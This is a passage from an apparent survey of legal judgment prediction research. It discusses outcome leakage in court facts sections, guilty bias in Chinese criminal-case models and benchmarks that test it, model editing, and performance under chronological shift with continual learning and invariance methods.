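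From 2016 to 2019, every model did much better with the final facts than with the communicated cases. Replacing the linear classifier with H-BERT raised the 2019 score from 0.79 to 0.92 on the final facts, but lowered it from 0.65 to 0.64 on the communicated cases. Some of the apparent progress in predicting the court may therefore have been progress in interpreting text written after the decision. The linear classifier still forecast 67% of 2019 outcomes correctly, compared with 58% for always answering "violation".

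In 2020 the gap almost disappeared because the scores on the final facts fell sharply. The researchers looked for a change in the length and vocabulary of the cases, the states involved, the court's policies and its document format, but found no explanation. This unexplained drop is a reason not to rely much on the exact size of the gap in other years.

The final facts were slightly longer, at about 2,000 words compared with 1,800. To check whether this explained the difference, the researchers cut words from the middle of each facts section until the lengths matched. The linear classifier's scores hardly fell, and its 2019 score rose from 0.79 to 0.83. The researchers inferred that the ruling had affected how the court wrote up the facts.

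Other differences between the texts could contribute. A communicated case gives only the applicant's side, while the final facts reflect the government's reply and the court's investigation. A one-sided complaint may contain little to suggest that the government will win, which could help explain why all three models were better at forecasting violations than non-violations.

The study also labelled applications "no violation" if the court had rejected them as inadmissible on their merits. The facts sections for these applications may have had the layout that distinguished inadmissible cases in the 2019 dataset. If so, part of the gap would come from the format of the final documents. That would still be outcome leakage, but it would be easier to remove than leakage from the choice and wording of facts.

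### Facts sections as a substitute for earlier documents

Researchers can reasonably argue that facts sections are the best public substitute for the parties' filings, which few courts publish. A facts section covers both sides, and researchers can delete any statement of the result. Documents written before the decision are also incomplete. COHUBICOL notes that a forecast from a communicated case rests on only part of what the judges will consider. The ECtHR communicates only about 15–20% of applications, so a model that predicts communicated cases well might not work for a new applicant. In criminal cases, the early documents may give mainly the prosecution's account.

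The defence works well for research that aims to classify decided cases. It is weaker for research that claims to forecast outcomes, since the facts section is complete partly because the court has already resolved what the parties disputed.

Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues describe an experiment in which information added by officials helped a model. Branting and colleagues tried to predict whether a US bar association would investigate a complaint against a lawyer or close it. Models that used the text of the complaint reached a weighted F1 of at most 0.52, and adding details such as the lawyer's history raised this to 0.55. With codes that intake staff had assigned to the allegations, the score reached 0.70. The codes existed before the final decision, so a forecast made at that stage could use them, but they would not yet exist when someone was deciding whether to file a complaint.

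Researchers can collect earlier documents on a large scale, at least in the United States. For *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation*, Lera, Firouzi and colleagues (2026) assembled 835,190 filings and court orders, including complaints, answers, motions and affidavits, from 102,721 civil cases in 12 states. The cases began between 1996 and 2022 and ended in a loss for the plaintiff (44%), a win (22%) or a settlement (34%). The researchers obtained the documents through commercial providers, so the collection isn't a free public substitute for published judgments.

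After each filing, their model estimates the probability of each outcome from the documents so far. Three rules are meant to keep out later information:

1. The researchers exclude the document that records the outcome and everything filed on or after its date.
2. When the model compares a case with similar ones, or uses the past results of a judge or law firm, it can draw only on cases that ended before the current one began.
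3. The earliest 80% of cases are for training and the latest 20% for testing.

The model uses earlier rulings in the same case, such as a decision on a motion to dismiss. A litigant making a forecast after those rulings would already know about them, so using them isn't leakage.

The model's forecasts were correct for 61% of test documents, compared with 45% for always predicting a settlement. When it gave a win or a loss a probability above 90%, it was right 95–97% of the time, but only about one document in twenty received such a confident forecast. Its predictions of a win were right 77% of the time, but it identified only 40% of the documents from cases that the plaintiff won.

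The 61% and the tribunal study's 62 aren't comparable, so their closeness doesn't show that leakage makes no difference. One figure is accuracy and the other is macro-F1, and settlement is a separate outcome in the US model but counts as a loss in the tribunal labels. Lera and colleagues also didn't run their model on the final judgments from the same cases, so we can't tell from their results how much leakage would have raised its score. The ECtHR comparison is better evidence of the effect of leakage, despite its age and the unexplained year.

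The US data are relevant to whether early documents give low scores only because they are incomplete. Lera and colleagues measured the uncertainty of each forecast by its entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability of outcome i. Entropy is 0 when the model is certain and about 1.10 when it assigns all three outcomes equal probability. Among cases with the same total number of documents, average entropy stayed between about 0.82 and 0.84 as the filings accumulated. A typical forecast was therefore slightly less certain than one with probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, which has an entropy of 0.80.

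Forecasts did not become more certain as the parties answered each other and the court ruled on motions, although they should have if missing information were the main obstacle. This suggests that a fuller record from before the decision might not raise scores to the level reached on facts sections. The evidence is indirect because entropy measures the model's confidence, not its accuracy, and a model that works from summaries and numerical features may miss what a lawyer would notice in a new filing.

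Documents written before the decision can also contain spurious features. A law firm that files thousands of similar debt claims may use the same template each time, and a model could learn to associate the template with winning. The template would be available before the decision, so it wouldn't be outcome leakage, but the prediction could still fail when another firm brought the same kind of claim in different words.

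## Training data with almost no acquittals

A criminal charge is made before the court's decision and isn't evidence of guilt, but it can predict a conviction almost perfectly. *The Cases LJP Never Sees* (Lu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the acquittal rate in Chinese public prosecutions has been below 0.1% since 2010. The rate is so low because, before trial, prosecutors drop most cases with too little evidence or with conduct that isn't a crime, as well as minor offences that they choose to excuse.

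Datasets of court judgments inherit this selection. To build CAIL2018, Xiao and colleagues started with 5.7 million criminal documents and kept only the judgments. Zambrano describes the prison-term label in such datasets as ranging from "not guilty" to a number of months, and finds it odd to put acquittals and sentences on one scale. In practice, few or no cases are labeled "not guilty". Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) report in *Beyond Guilt* that all the public cases in the existing Chinese datasets ended in guilty verdicts.

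A model trained on these cases has to distinguish theft from robbery, so it learns which words go with which charge. It doesn't need to learn to check whether the goods belonged to someone else, or whether the defendant was old enough to be criminally responsible, because the answer never changes the label. The rule "the charge is established if the text alleges it" has the same loss on the training data as the rule "the charge is established if the facts prove every element of it", and is much easier to learn.

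The first rule works very well for forecasting Chinese trials. It fails on cases that haven't been through the same selection, such as when a prosecutor uses the model to decide which suspects to charge. Part of that failure is label shift, since more of those suspects should go free. But a model that has learned only the first rule can't identify which ones, however well someone adjusts it to the new proportions.

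### A legal model that never acquitted

Under Chinese criminal law, as under German and Japanese law, a court considers three questions in order: whether the conduct meets the elements of the offence, whether it was unlawful or justified by something such as self-defence, and whether the person is culpable or excused by age or mental illness. Zhang and colleagues used these questions to build LJPIV, a judgment prediction dataset that includes innocent verdicts. They took cases from CAIL2018 and two smaller Chinese collections, ELAM and LeCaRD, and had a language model rewrite half of them so that the defendant was innocent.

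The crime of illegal logging requires at least 10 cubic metres of timber, so in one example the language model changed the amount to 3. In others, it made the defendant act in self-defence or made them too young to be criminally liable. Some rewrites were illogical, such as one that treated a fracture as a minor injury. Five legal annotators therefore checked random samples over five rounds and corrected the errors they found.

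The researchers then tested DISC-LawLLM, a Chinese legal model whose developers had fine-tuned it on about 27,000 judgment-prediction examples. On the CAIL2018 test cases, it got 171 of the 280 guilty cases right (61.07%) and none of the 280 innocent cases, which included all three kinds of innocent defendant. Zhang and colleagues think the likely cause is overfitting to training data that contained only guilty verdicts.

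The wording of the prompt probably contributes too. Qwen2-7B, a general-purpose model, reached 29.82% accuracy on the same cases when the researchers only asked it to predict the conviction, wording that suggests the defendant is guilty. Without further training, its accuracy rose to 35.18% when they told it to consider innocence, and to 50.71% when they asked the three legal questions separately.

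Fine-tuning on 1,120 cases, half of them innocent, raised Qwen2's accuracy to 82.68%, or 86.96% with the three questions. The gains were smaller on other collections. On the 80 LeCaRD cases, the model fine-tuned to give a verdict directly had an accuracy of 52.50% but a macro-F1 of only 8.15. Half of those defendants are innocent, and the rest face 30 different charges. The paper doesn't break down the errors, but a model that called nearly everyone innocent and named one or two charges correctly would get roughly these scores. Fine-tuning may have overcorrected the model's tendency to convict, making it acquit too readily.

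### False-guilty and false-non-guilty errors

Guilty bias is a model's tendency to predict that a charge is established when the facts don't establish it. Researchers measure it with the false-guilty rate, the share of cases with an unestablished charge in which the model predicts that the charge is established. The false-non-guilty rate measures the opposite error, rejecting a charge that the facts do establish.

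Neither rate means much without the other. Suppose a model ignores the facts and answers "guilty" at random in 90% of cases. Its false-guilty rate is 90% and its false-non-guilty rate is 10%. If it instead answers "guilty" in 20% of cases, the false-guilty rate falls to 20%, but the false-non-guilty rate rises to 80%. The two rates always add up to 100% for such a model, because its answers don't depend on the case. A sum well below 100% shows that the model responds to some difference between guilty and non-guilty cases, although the difference may not be a legal one.

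*OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Jeong and Lee, 2026) shows how far such a drift can go. Jeong and Lee added a simulated defence lawyer to a model fine-tuned on LJPIV. On the rewritten ELAM cases, the model's false-guilty rate fell from 47.60% to 0.40%, but its false-non-guilty rate rose from 2.40% to 99.60%. If they had reported only the false-guilty rate, the change would have looked like a near-perfect correction.

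### Real acquittals from South Korea

Jeong and Lee object to earlier work because judgments describe the facts from the prosecution's point of view, so a model reading them starts from a one-sided account. They also argue that LJPIV's rewritten cases contain artificial cues of innocence, which models learn as shortcuts. In their example, a man chokes his wife to stop her from jumping off a building, continues until she stops reacting, then locks the door so nobody can come in and hurt her. His intention to save her is stated outright and fits badly with everything else he does.

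To test models on real acquittals, researchers collected 3,412 first-instance judgments from South Korean criminal courts, including 2,121 acquittals. They found the acquittals by searching for legal phrases such as "self-defence" and "lack of proof", and a police investigator checked which of the three legal questions each acquittal depended on.

The paper's method, OBJECTION, needs no training. One language model plays both judge and defence lawyer. For each legal question, the judge gives a first answer, the lawyer argues against it from the facts, and the judge decides again. If the answer favours the defendant, the process stops with an acquittal. The table compares it with three other methods, all based on Qwen2.5-7B. Each cell gives the false-guilty rate, then the false-non-guilty rate, in per cent.

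| Method | Rewritten CAIL2018 | Rewritten ELAM | Korean judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with the three questions | 53.21 / 3.93 | 56.40 / 5.60 | 84.49 / 9.99 |
| Fine-tuned on LJPIV | 9.29 / 27.14 | 47.60 / 2.40 | 82.93 / 50.12 |
| Debate between three copies of the model | 22.14 / 27.50 | 27.00 / 15.00 | 42.95 / 5.34 |
| OBJECTION | 10.71 / 33.93 | 23.20 / 21.60 | 16.69 / 31.29 |

Compared with the prompt, fine-tuning lowered the false-guilty rate by 44 points on cases like those in its training data, by 9 points on the other rewritten collection, and by less than 2 points on real acquittals. We would expect this pattern if the model had learned cues that only rewritten cases contain.

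We might also expect it from a model trained on Chinese cases and tested on Korean ones, because the country, the criminal code and the style of the judgments changed along with the source of the innocent cases. A model that relied on artificial cues would find none in the Korean judgments and should call almost everyone guilty. But the fine-tuned model did so for 83% of the acquitted defendants and only 50% of the convicted ones, which is worse than random guessing. Jeong and Lee don't explain this, and they didn't remove the suspected cues from the rewritten cases to test whether the model relied on them.

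OBJECTION did much better than the prompt alone on the Korean judgments. Its two error rates add up to 48%, compared with 94% for the prompt. But the debate method's rates also add up to 48%. OBJECTION has a much lower false-guilty rate than the debate method because it accepts more false acquittals, not because it separates the cases better. Jeong and Lee defend this trade-off by arguing that a false conviction is irreversible and a false acquittal can be corrected. A court might well make the same choice about which errors to accept.

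The benefit also depended on the model. With GPT-4.1 mini, a commercial model from 2025, OBJECTION lowered the false-guilty rate on the Korean judgments only slightly, from 59.71% to 58.46%.

### Pairs of cases and a test that removes evidence

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *PROSE*, built CAIL-MC, a dataset that tests for both kinds of error at once. The model receives a description of the facts and a named charge, and decides whether the facts establish the charge. The main part of the dataset consists of matched pairs, in which one version of a case establishes the charge and the other changes a decisive fact so that it doesn't.

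The researchers began with 20,055 cases from CAIL2018. A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, removed wording that revealed the verdict, chose a legal ground for innocence, and wrote the second version. It could replace a fact that the offence requires, or add a justification or a reason why the defendant wasn't culpable. Its instructions banned phrases such as "not guilty" and told it to fit the new facts to the story. After automatic checks, two law students independently reviewed each of the remaining 12,564 pairs, and a law professor decided the 1,492 on which they disagreed. The team kept 11,478 pairs covering 261 charges. (Xiao and colleagues list only 202 charges in CAIL2018, and the new paper doesn't explain the difference.)

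The second part of CAIL-MC, the evidence track, tests what happens when evidence is missing. It uses 70 cases from LeCaRD and 200 from Criminal-S, another Chinese collection, and each appears in four versions:

1. The full version contains all the facts that support the charge.
2. The partial-sufficient version omits background and repetition but still establishes the charge.
3. The partial-insufficient version omits at least one fact that the charge needs.
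4. The allegation-only version is a single sentence stating that the defendant is accused of being involved in the named crime.

The correct answer is "established" for the first two and "not established" for the others, so a model that always gives the same answer is 50% accurate. Another language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, wrote the shortened versions, and people with legal training reviewed them. Its instructions were to make the partial versions similar in length, so that a model couldn't succeed just by treating short texts as weak cases.

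Wang and colleagues fine-tuned two small open models, Qwen3-8B and GLM-4-9B, on 9,181 of the pairs. This almost eliminated errors on one test of guilty bias, the held-out pairs, where macro-F1 rose from 70.58 to 98.87 for Qwen and from 73.63 to 98.78 for GLM. But it made the bias much worse on the other test, the evidence track, where the fine-tuned models were only 49.64–51.00% accurate and had false-guilty rates of 94.29–97.25%. For Qwen on the Criminal-S cases, fine-tuning raised the false-guilty rate from 63.00% to 96.50%.

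### What the fine-tuned models may have learned

A shortcut made possible by how the researchers built the pairs would explain this. In the training data, a charge fails because the text contains something that defeats it, never because evidence is missing. In almost two thirds of the pairs, the outcome depends on unlawfulness or culpability, and the language model that wrote them usually had to add facts, such as an attack on the defendant. A model trained on these pairs could therefore learn to answer "established" unless it finds an added excuse. That rule would do very well on held-out pairs, since the same language model wrote them under the same instructions, but it would also accept a bare accusation because it contains no excuse.

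Some of the additions were also formulaic. The instructions required every version based on mental incapacity to state that the defendant had undergone a forensic psychiatric evaluation. Few ordinary descriptions of a crime mention one, so the word "psychiatric" may have been enough to identify many of these versions. Traces of the language model's style could also have helped, although the language model had edited both versions of each case.

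A further experiment by Wang and colleagues rules out the evidence track's unfamiliar collections as the reason the models failed. They reduced the 1,150 charge-established texts in the CAIL2018 test set to bare accusations. The original Qwen accepted the charge in 93.8% of them, and the fine-tuned Qwen accepted it in all of them.

The researchers also tested whether the fine-tuned model's threshold for answering "established" was simply too low. A model normally gives that answer when its margin, the score for "established" minus the score for "not established", is above zero. If the fine-tuned model still responded to evidence, a higher threshold would separate strong cases from bare accusations. But the fine-tuned Qwen's average margin was 4.84 for bare accusations and 4.59 for the full facts. With a threshold of 6.25, it answered "established" for 12.5% of the bare accusations and only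 18.7% of the full cases. The researchers tried a higher threshold only with Qwen. It might have helped with the fine-tuned GLM, whose average margin rose from 4.53 for bare accusations to 6.88 for the full facts.

The results are consistent with the models having learned a shortcut, which is all Wang and colleagues claim, but they don't prove it. Self-defence and mental incapacity are real legal grounds for acquittal. A model that had learned to recognise them properly could make the same mistakes if it had never seen a case fail for lack of evidence. The cause would then be a gap in its training rather than reliance on a spurious feature.

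Training on the pairs can also produce the opposite error. When the researchers fine-tuned Qwen on the same pairs with the three legal questions instead of a single verdict, it rejected 80.71% of the established charges in the LeCaRD cases and 87.75% of those in Criminal-S. How they posed the question evidently mattered as much as how they built the pairs.

To settle the matter, a researcher would have to add the suspected cue to a case without changing the right answer, for example by including a psychiatric evaluation that found the defendant fully responsible. If the fine-tuned model then switched to "not established", it would be reacting to the mention of an evaluation rather than its result. Wang and colleagues don't report such a test.

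### Editing the model

Wang and colleagues propose PROSE, an alternative to ordinary fine-tuning that makes a targeted change to one layer of the model. It uses the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer computes as the model processes a text. When the model classifies both versions of a pair correctly, the difference between their hidden states gives a direction from "established" towards "not established".

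The researchers first tested this idea without changing the model permanently. They added such directions to the hidden states of cases that Qwen had wrongly judged established, and could reverse its answer in 71–83% of them. But the same push also weakened its correct verdicts on the matching versions. PROSE tries to keep the first effect and limit the second:

1. For each training pair in which the model accepts the charge in both versions, it computes a direction. This combines the pattern from correctly judged pairs with the change that would lower the margin fastest in this particular case.
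2. It weakens the part of the direction that also affects correct guilty verdicts. Removing that part entirely left the researchers able to reverse only 10–20% of the wrong answers, so they reduce it by a fifth.
3. It searches for a small push in that direction that is just enough to change the answer to "not established".
4. It changes the layer's weights so that the model produces these pushes by itself, while changing as little as possible in cases it already judges correctly.

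The last step is a form of least-squares regression. Let K contain the layer's inputs for the cases to be repaired, T the desired pushes and ΔW the change in weights. Let Kₐ contain the inputs for each group a of cases to be protected. The method minimises

‖ΔW K − T‖² / n + Σₐ ωₐ ‖ΔW Kₐ‖² / nₐ + μ ‖ΔW‖²

The first term is small when the new weights produce the desired pushes. The second penalises any effect on the protected groups, with ωₐ setting how much each group matters, and the third penalises large changes in general. n and nₐ are the numbers of inputs. The researchers do this once for each of the three legal questions. The edited model then works like any other and needs no second version of the case.

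### What the edit gained

On the held-out pairs, PROSE did worse than fine-tuning but better than the other methods tested. Among the pairs in which the original model had accepted the charge in both versions, the edited Qwen got both versions right in 76.34% and the edited GLM in 62.16%, compared with about 95% or more after fine-tuning.

To test whether PROSE had merely made the models more reluctant to convict, the researchers left each original model unchanged and subtracted a constant from all its margins, chosen to correct as many false guilty verdicts as PROSE did. For Qwen, this reversed 17.5% of the correct guilty verdicts, while PROSE reversed 8.5%. For GLM, the figures were 24.3% and 7.1%. PROSE is therefore more selective than a uniform shift towards "not guilty".

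Much of PROSE's effect is still a general drift that lowers the margin for both versions in a pair. Among the pairs that Qwen originally got wrong, the median margin fell by 0.51 for the version that should change and by 0.47 for the version that should not. The typical difference within a pair was only 0.066, but this was often enough to put the two versions on opposite sides of the threshold, which is why PROSE helped.

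On the evidence track, fine-tuning raised the original models' false-guilty rates and PROSE lowered them, but many errors remained. The table shows Qwen's false-guilty and false-non-guilty rates in per cent, and includes OBJECTION, which Wang and colleagues also tested.

| Method | LeCaRD | Criminal-S |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 85.00 / 3.57 | 63.00 / 3.25 |
| Fine-tuned on the pairs | 94.29 / 6.43 | 96.50 / 1.50 |
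| PROSE | 45.71 / 13.57 | 49.50 / 13.75 |
| OBJECTION | 15.00 / 37.86 | 20.50 / 32.75 |

With PROSE, both models still accepted about 46–50% of the charges that the evidence didn't establish. On Criminal-S, Qwen's false-guilty rate fell, but more false-non-guilty errors largely offset this, so its accuracy was 68.38%, only 1.5 points above the original model's. On LeCaRD, accuracy rose much more, from about 56% to 70.36%.

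OBJECTION was more accurate than PROSE with Qwen on both collections (73.57% and 73.38%), but less accurate with GLM (59.64% against 66.79%, and 69.38% against 71.88%). The methods that have a model argue with itself, including OBJECTION, took at least 47 times as long per case as PROSE. PROSE needed one or two hours of computing for the edit and no extra time afterwards.

The remaining errors are probably concentrated in the partial-insufficient versions, the harder half of the test. On CAIL2018 texts reduced to bare accusations, PROSE lowered Qwen's acceptance rate from 93.8% to 10.3%. If Qwen with PROSE also accepted about 10% of the bare accusations in Criminal-S, it must have accepted almost 90% of the partial-insufficient versions to reach a false-guilty rate of 49.50%. This is only an estimate, but the average margins are consistent with it, since they were negative for bare accusations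 and slightly positive for partial-insufficient versions.

The bare accusations all use one fixed sentence in which only the name of the crime changes, so a model could reject them by recognising the sentence, without weighing any evidence. The partial-insufficient versions are closer to what a defence lawyer deals with, a file with a plausible story but a gap in the proof.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed sentence and the small number of source cases limit the test. They also used synthetic cases, chosen to cover different charges and legal grounds, so the error rates don't estimate how often a model would be wrong about real defendants. The two models are small by current standards, and the researchers fitted each edit only once.

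### Real decisions not to prosecute

Lu and colleagues use real cases that prosecutors dropped, which avoids the need for synthetic examples of innocence. Their benchmark contains 4,630 decisions from Chinese prosecutors' offices between 2014 and 2026. A model has to predict whether the prosecutor charged the suspect and, if not, which of three grounds applied: insufficient evidence, no criminal liability, or an offence too minor to punish.

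Another study tested much larger models than Wang and colleagues did, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. When the five commercial models only had to separate prosecution from non-prosecution, their F1 scores were 0.88–0.93 for prosecution and 0.47–0.65 for non-prosecution. Non-prosecution is the rarer class, which tends to lower its F1 score even if a model has no bias. The scores also don't show which way the errors went, so they are weaker evidence of bias toward guilty verdicts than separate false-guilty and false-non-guilty rates would be.

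Legal experts also added details to some descriptions that were too short to support the prosecutor's decision, and these additions may have introduced new cues. Still, the benchmark offers real examples of the outcomes that court datasets lack. Lu and colleagues used them to test an obvious remedy, increasing the share of each kind of decision in turn while training models with rewards for correct answers. The models either gave the newly more common answer more often or learned too little to distinguish the difficult cases.

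## Later cases, amended statutes and unfamiliar courts

The Chinese models failed on kinds of cases that their training data excluded. A model can also fail on cases that arose after its developers collected the data, or on cases from a court they never sampled. Performance can drop because the cases are harder or the law has changed, as well as because the model relied on a spurious feature, so a study that measures a drop also needs evidence linking it to such a feature.

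### Random and chronological splits

Chalkidis and Søgaard measured how much a random split overstates performance on later documents. They trained a small version of Legal-BERT on UK-LEX and EUR-LEX, once with a random split and once with a chronological one, and did the same with a general BERT model on a set of biomedical articles.

| Dataset | Topics | Random split (micro-F1 / macro-F1) | Chronological split (micro-F1 / macro-F1) |
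|---|---|---|---|
| UK-LEX | 18 | 89.3 / 87.5 | 80.4 / 75.3 |
| UK-LEX | 69 | 78.2 / 45.6 | 69.2 / 36.6 |
| EUR-LEX | 20 | 86.8 / 76.5 | 79.3 / 64.4 |
| EUR-LEX | 100 | 77.6 / 49.8 | 68.4 / 40.4 |
| Biomedical articles | 16 | 86.5 / 75.9 | 86.0 / 74.9 |
| Biomedical articles | 112 | 71.9 / 48.2 | 68.6 / 47.1 |

On legislation, the chronological split lowered macro-F1 by 9 to 12 points. Chalkidis and Søgaard attribute the loss to changes in how common each topic is, but their biomedical results suggest that other factors matter too. With 16 topics, the label proportions in the biomedical training and test sets differed 29 times as much under the chronological split as under the random one, compared with five to nine times for legislation, yet macro-F1 fell by only one point. These multiples are hard to compare across datasets, because 29 times a very small difference may still be small. Chalkidis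 and Søgaard think the biomedical model did well because it had more training data and plenty of examples of most topics.

They did not test whether the classifiers relied on any particular feature, so their results don't show whether shortcuts contributed to the loss.

### Older and newer training cases

Santosh, Vuong and Grabmair (2024) argue in *ChronosLex* that both the wording of legal texts and their mix of topics change over time. They split each training set chronologically into two equal halves, trained a model on each half, and tested both models on the same later documents, so neither the amount of training data nor the difficulty of the test can explain a gap between the two models.

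They also measured how much the vocabulary of each half differed from that of the test set, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For two word distributions P and Q with average M = (P + Q)/2, it is

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ p(w) log [p(w)/m(w)] + ½ Σ q(w) log [q(w)/m(w)]

where the sums run over all words w. The result is 0 if every word is equally common in both sets, and it grows as they diverge. The table gives the version that the researchers calculated separately for each label and then averaged, which reduces the influence of changes in the mix of labels. Standard deviations are in brackets.

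| Dataset | Divergence from test set (older / newer half) | Macro-F1, older half | Macro-F1, newer half | Macro-F1, all training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK-LEX, 18 topics | 0.384 / 0.328 | 72.92 (3.86) | 73.26 (1.67) | 74.96 (3.44) |
| UK-LEX, 69 topics | 0.412 / 0.366 | 50.54 (6.73) | 52.38 (8.96) | 54.89 (12.34) |
| EUR-LEX, 21 topics | 0.379 / 0.288 | 59.16 (0.66) | 64.08 (0.36) | 67.70 (1.01) |
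| EUR-LEX, 127 topics | 0.409 / 0.324 | 38.35 (0.81) | 43.69 (1.26) | 44.17 (1.25) |
| ECtHR, articles violated | 0.306 / 0.247 | 47.72 (3.05) | 52.31 (5.76) | 53.31 (8.36) |
| ECtHR, articles alleged | 0.318 / 0.266 | 43.77 (2.48) | 49.11 (3.99) | 51.93 (1.07) |

The newer half gave better results on all six tasks. The evidence is strongest for EUR-LEX, where the gap of about five points is several times the standard deviations. The gap is similar for ECtHR violations, but the scores vary so much that it could partly be due to chance. The gap is hardly present for UK-LEX with 18 topics.

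Vocabulary doesn't fully explain the advantage of newer data. On ECtHR allegations, moving to the newer half reduced the divergence by 0.052 and raised macro-F1 by 5.3 points. On UK-LEX with 18 topics, it reduced the divergence slightly more, by 0.056, but raised macro-F1 by only 0.3 points.

Shortcuts could contribute to this advantage. Recent ECtHR judgments resemble the test cases both in the case law they apply and in the registry's drafting habits. A model that relied on a stock phrase could benefit from newer training data as much as one that had learned the recent case law. Deleting the paragraph numbers and stock phrases from the test cases would help to separate these two effects. If the newer half then lost its advantage, drafting habits were probably the cause.

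### Testing one period after another

A single chronological split can also give misleading results if something unusual happened during the test period, such as Brexit or the pandemic. Santosh and colleagues therefore use streaming evaluation, which repeats the test at many dates. For the ECtHR, they train a model on all cases up to a given year, test it on the next year's cases, add those cases to the training data and repeat. They report results from 2004 onwards. For legislation, each step covers two years. Because of the unexplained drop in scores on the court's final facts sections in 2020, a researcher who had tested only on that year would have reached very different conclusions about those models.

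Streaming evaluation simulates a developer who retrains the model at every step. A court that installed a model and left it unchanged for five years would face a larger shift than these tests measure.

The average over all the years can also hide a shortcut. Suppose the registry changes its template in 2012 and a model's macro-F1 falls by 30 points on that year's cases. The next model trains on the 2012 cases and learns the new template, so the score recovers. The failure lowers the 15-year average by only two points. Anyone looking for shortcuts should examine the yearly scores, especially for years when the court changed how it wrote its judgments.

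### Continual learning

Developers normally shuffle the training cases, so a judgment from 2002 may appear next to one from 2015. Santosh and colleagues instead tried incremental training, which trains the model on one period at a time in chronological order. The most recent cases come last, so they have the most influence on the final model, but the model may forget what it learned from earlier cases.

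Continual learning methods try to prevent this forgetting. The study compared five of them:

- Elastic weight consolidation penalises changes to parameters that mattered for earlier cases. It adds λ Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)² to the loss, where θᵢ* is the earlier value of parameter i, Fᵢ estimates its importance, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.
- Experience replay stores some earlier cases and mixes them with the new ones.
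- A-GEM also stores earlier cases, and restricts updates that would increase the loss on them.
- LoRA freezes the original parameters and trains small additional matrices.
- Adapters also leave the original parameters frozen, but insert small trainable modules between the layers.

In streaming evaluation, incremental training alone did better than ordinary training on UK-LEX but worse on EUR-LEX and the ECtHR cases. Adding continual learning usually more than made up for the loss, with the largest gains on legislation. With LoRA, for example, macro-F1 was 40.39 on EUR-LEX with 127 topics, compared with 35.59 for ordinary training, and 52.54 on ECtHR violations, compared with 51.38.

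Santosh and colleagues write that all the continual learning methods beat ordinary training on every dataset and measure in this evaluation, but their results contain small exceptions. On ECtHR allegations, ordinary training had a macro-F1 of 47.22, above elastic weight consolidation (46.60), A-GEM (46.70) and LoRA (47.09).

The allegations task was also the exception on the fixed chronological split, where none of the five methods beat ordinary training on macro-F1 or micro-F1. Santosh and colleagues attribute this to the spurious correlations that the 2022 study had found in the ECtHR data. They suggest that these features are hard to unlearn because the model learns them early and they persist over time.

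This explanation is a conjecture, since they did not test whether continual learning worked better once spurious features were removed. There are also reasons to doubt it. A correlation that persists into the test period would raise a model's score, so the explanation only works if some features were predictive throughout training and then stopped being predictive. Ordinary training would have learned those features too. The violations task uses the same judgments, with the same drafting habits, yet elastic weight consolidation raised its macro-F1 from 53.31 to 56.25. The 2022 audit also found that predictions of allegations depended less on a few suspicious words than predictions in the other tasks did.

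### Training for stability across periods

Invariance methods relate more directly to shortcuts. They look for features whose relationship to the outcome stays the same across different parts of the training data, because that relationship may also hold in new data.

Suppose a legal signal matches the outcome in 80% of cases throughout the training years, while a stock phrase matches the outcome in 95% of the older cases and 85% of the newer ones. Ordinary training would favour the phrase. An invariance method could shift weight to the legal signal because the phrase has become less reliable. But if the registry had used the phrase in the same way throughout the training years, the phrase would look as stable as the legal signal, and the method would have no basis for discarding it.

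Santosh and colleagues tested three such methods, treating windows of consecutive periods as the parts to compare:

- DeepCORAL penalises differences between periods in the mean and covariance of the model's internal features.
- GroupDRO gives more weight to the periods in which the model does worst.
- Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for features that allow one final classifier to be the best choice in every period.

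A common form of IRM minimises

Σₑ [Rₑ(f) + λ ‖∇w Rₑ(w·f)‖²], with the gradient taken at w = 1

Here Rₑ(f) is the average loss of model f on period e, and w is a dummy multiplier on all the model's outputs. If the gradient for a period isn't zero, making the outputs larger or smaller would reduce the loss there, so the classifier isn't ideal for that period. In the example, a model that gave the phrase the right weight for the older cases would be overconfident in the newer ones, and IRM would penalise it.

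The table gives results from the streaming evaluation, as macro-F1 / micro-F1.

| Training method | EUR-LEX, 127 topics | ECtHR, articles violated | ECtHR, articles alleged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 35.59 / 66.16 | 51.38 / 69.30 | 47.22 / 74.86 |
| Incremental | 34.61 / 65.89 | 49.86 / 68.27 | 46.73 / 74.27 |
| Incremental with experience replay | 39.61 / 66.88 | 51.82 / 70.18 | 47.46 / 74.91 |
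| Incremental with LoRA | 40.39 / 67.16 | 52.54 / 70.43 | 47.09 / 75.13 |
| DeepCORAL | 30.50 / 60.62 | 45.48 / 72.19 | 40.81 / 70.27 |
| IRM | 34.82 / 62.76 | 48.74 / 76.32 | 45.82 / 73.42 |
| GroupDRO | 34.69 / 63.99 | 46.02 / 74.75 | 45.30 / 72.93 |

All three invariance methods had lower macro-F1 than ordinary training on every dataset, but higher micro-F1 on ECtHR violations, where IRM led by seven points. The same reversal appeared on the fixed split, where the three methods scored 68.2–68.6 and ordinary training scored 66.95. The paper's text says that all three methods did worse than ordinary training, which is wrong for these micro-F1 results.

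Higher micro-F1 with lower macro-F1 suggests that the methods did better on common articles and worse on rare ones. The models may have dropped a shortcut that had been causing errors on the common articles. Equally, they may have predicted common articles more readily, since Article 6 is at issue in most of the cases. Scores for each article, or a test with the stock phrases removed, would help decide between these explanations.

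Invariance can also be the wrong goal in law. If a legislature raises the threshold for serious theft, the value of the stolen goods remains legally decisive, but its relationship to the charge changes. A method that penalises unstable relationships may then discard the value, even though the new law depends on it. Santosh and colleagues similarly suggest that their results arose because invariance methods suppress changes over time, while continual learning adapts to them.

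Chalkidis and Søgaard had obtained much better results with some of the same algorithms, but they compared topics instead of periods. IRM raised macro-F1 from 36.6 to 59.6 on UK-LEX with 69 topics, and from 40.7 to 54.8 on EUR-LEX with 100. Micro-F1 rose by less than three points on each dataset. Most of the improvement came from rare topics. For the rarer half of the UK-LEX topics, macro-F1 rose from 17.0 to 56.3.

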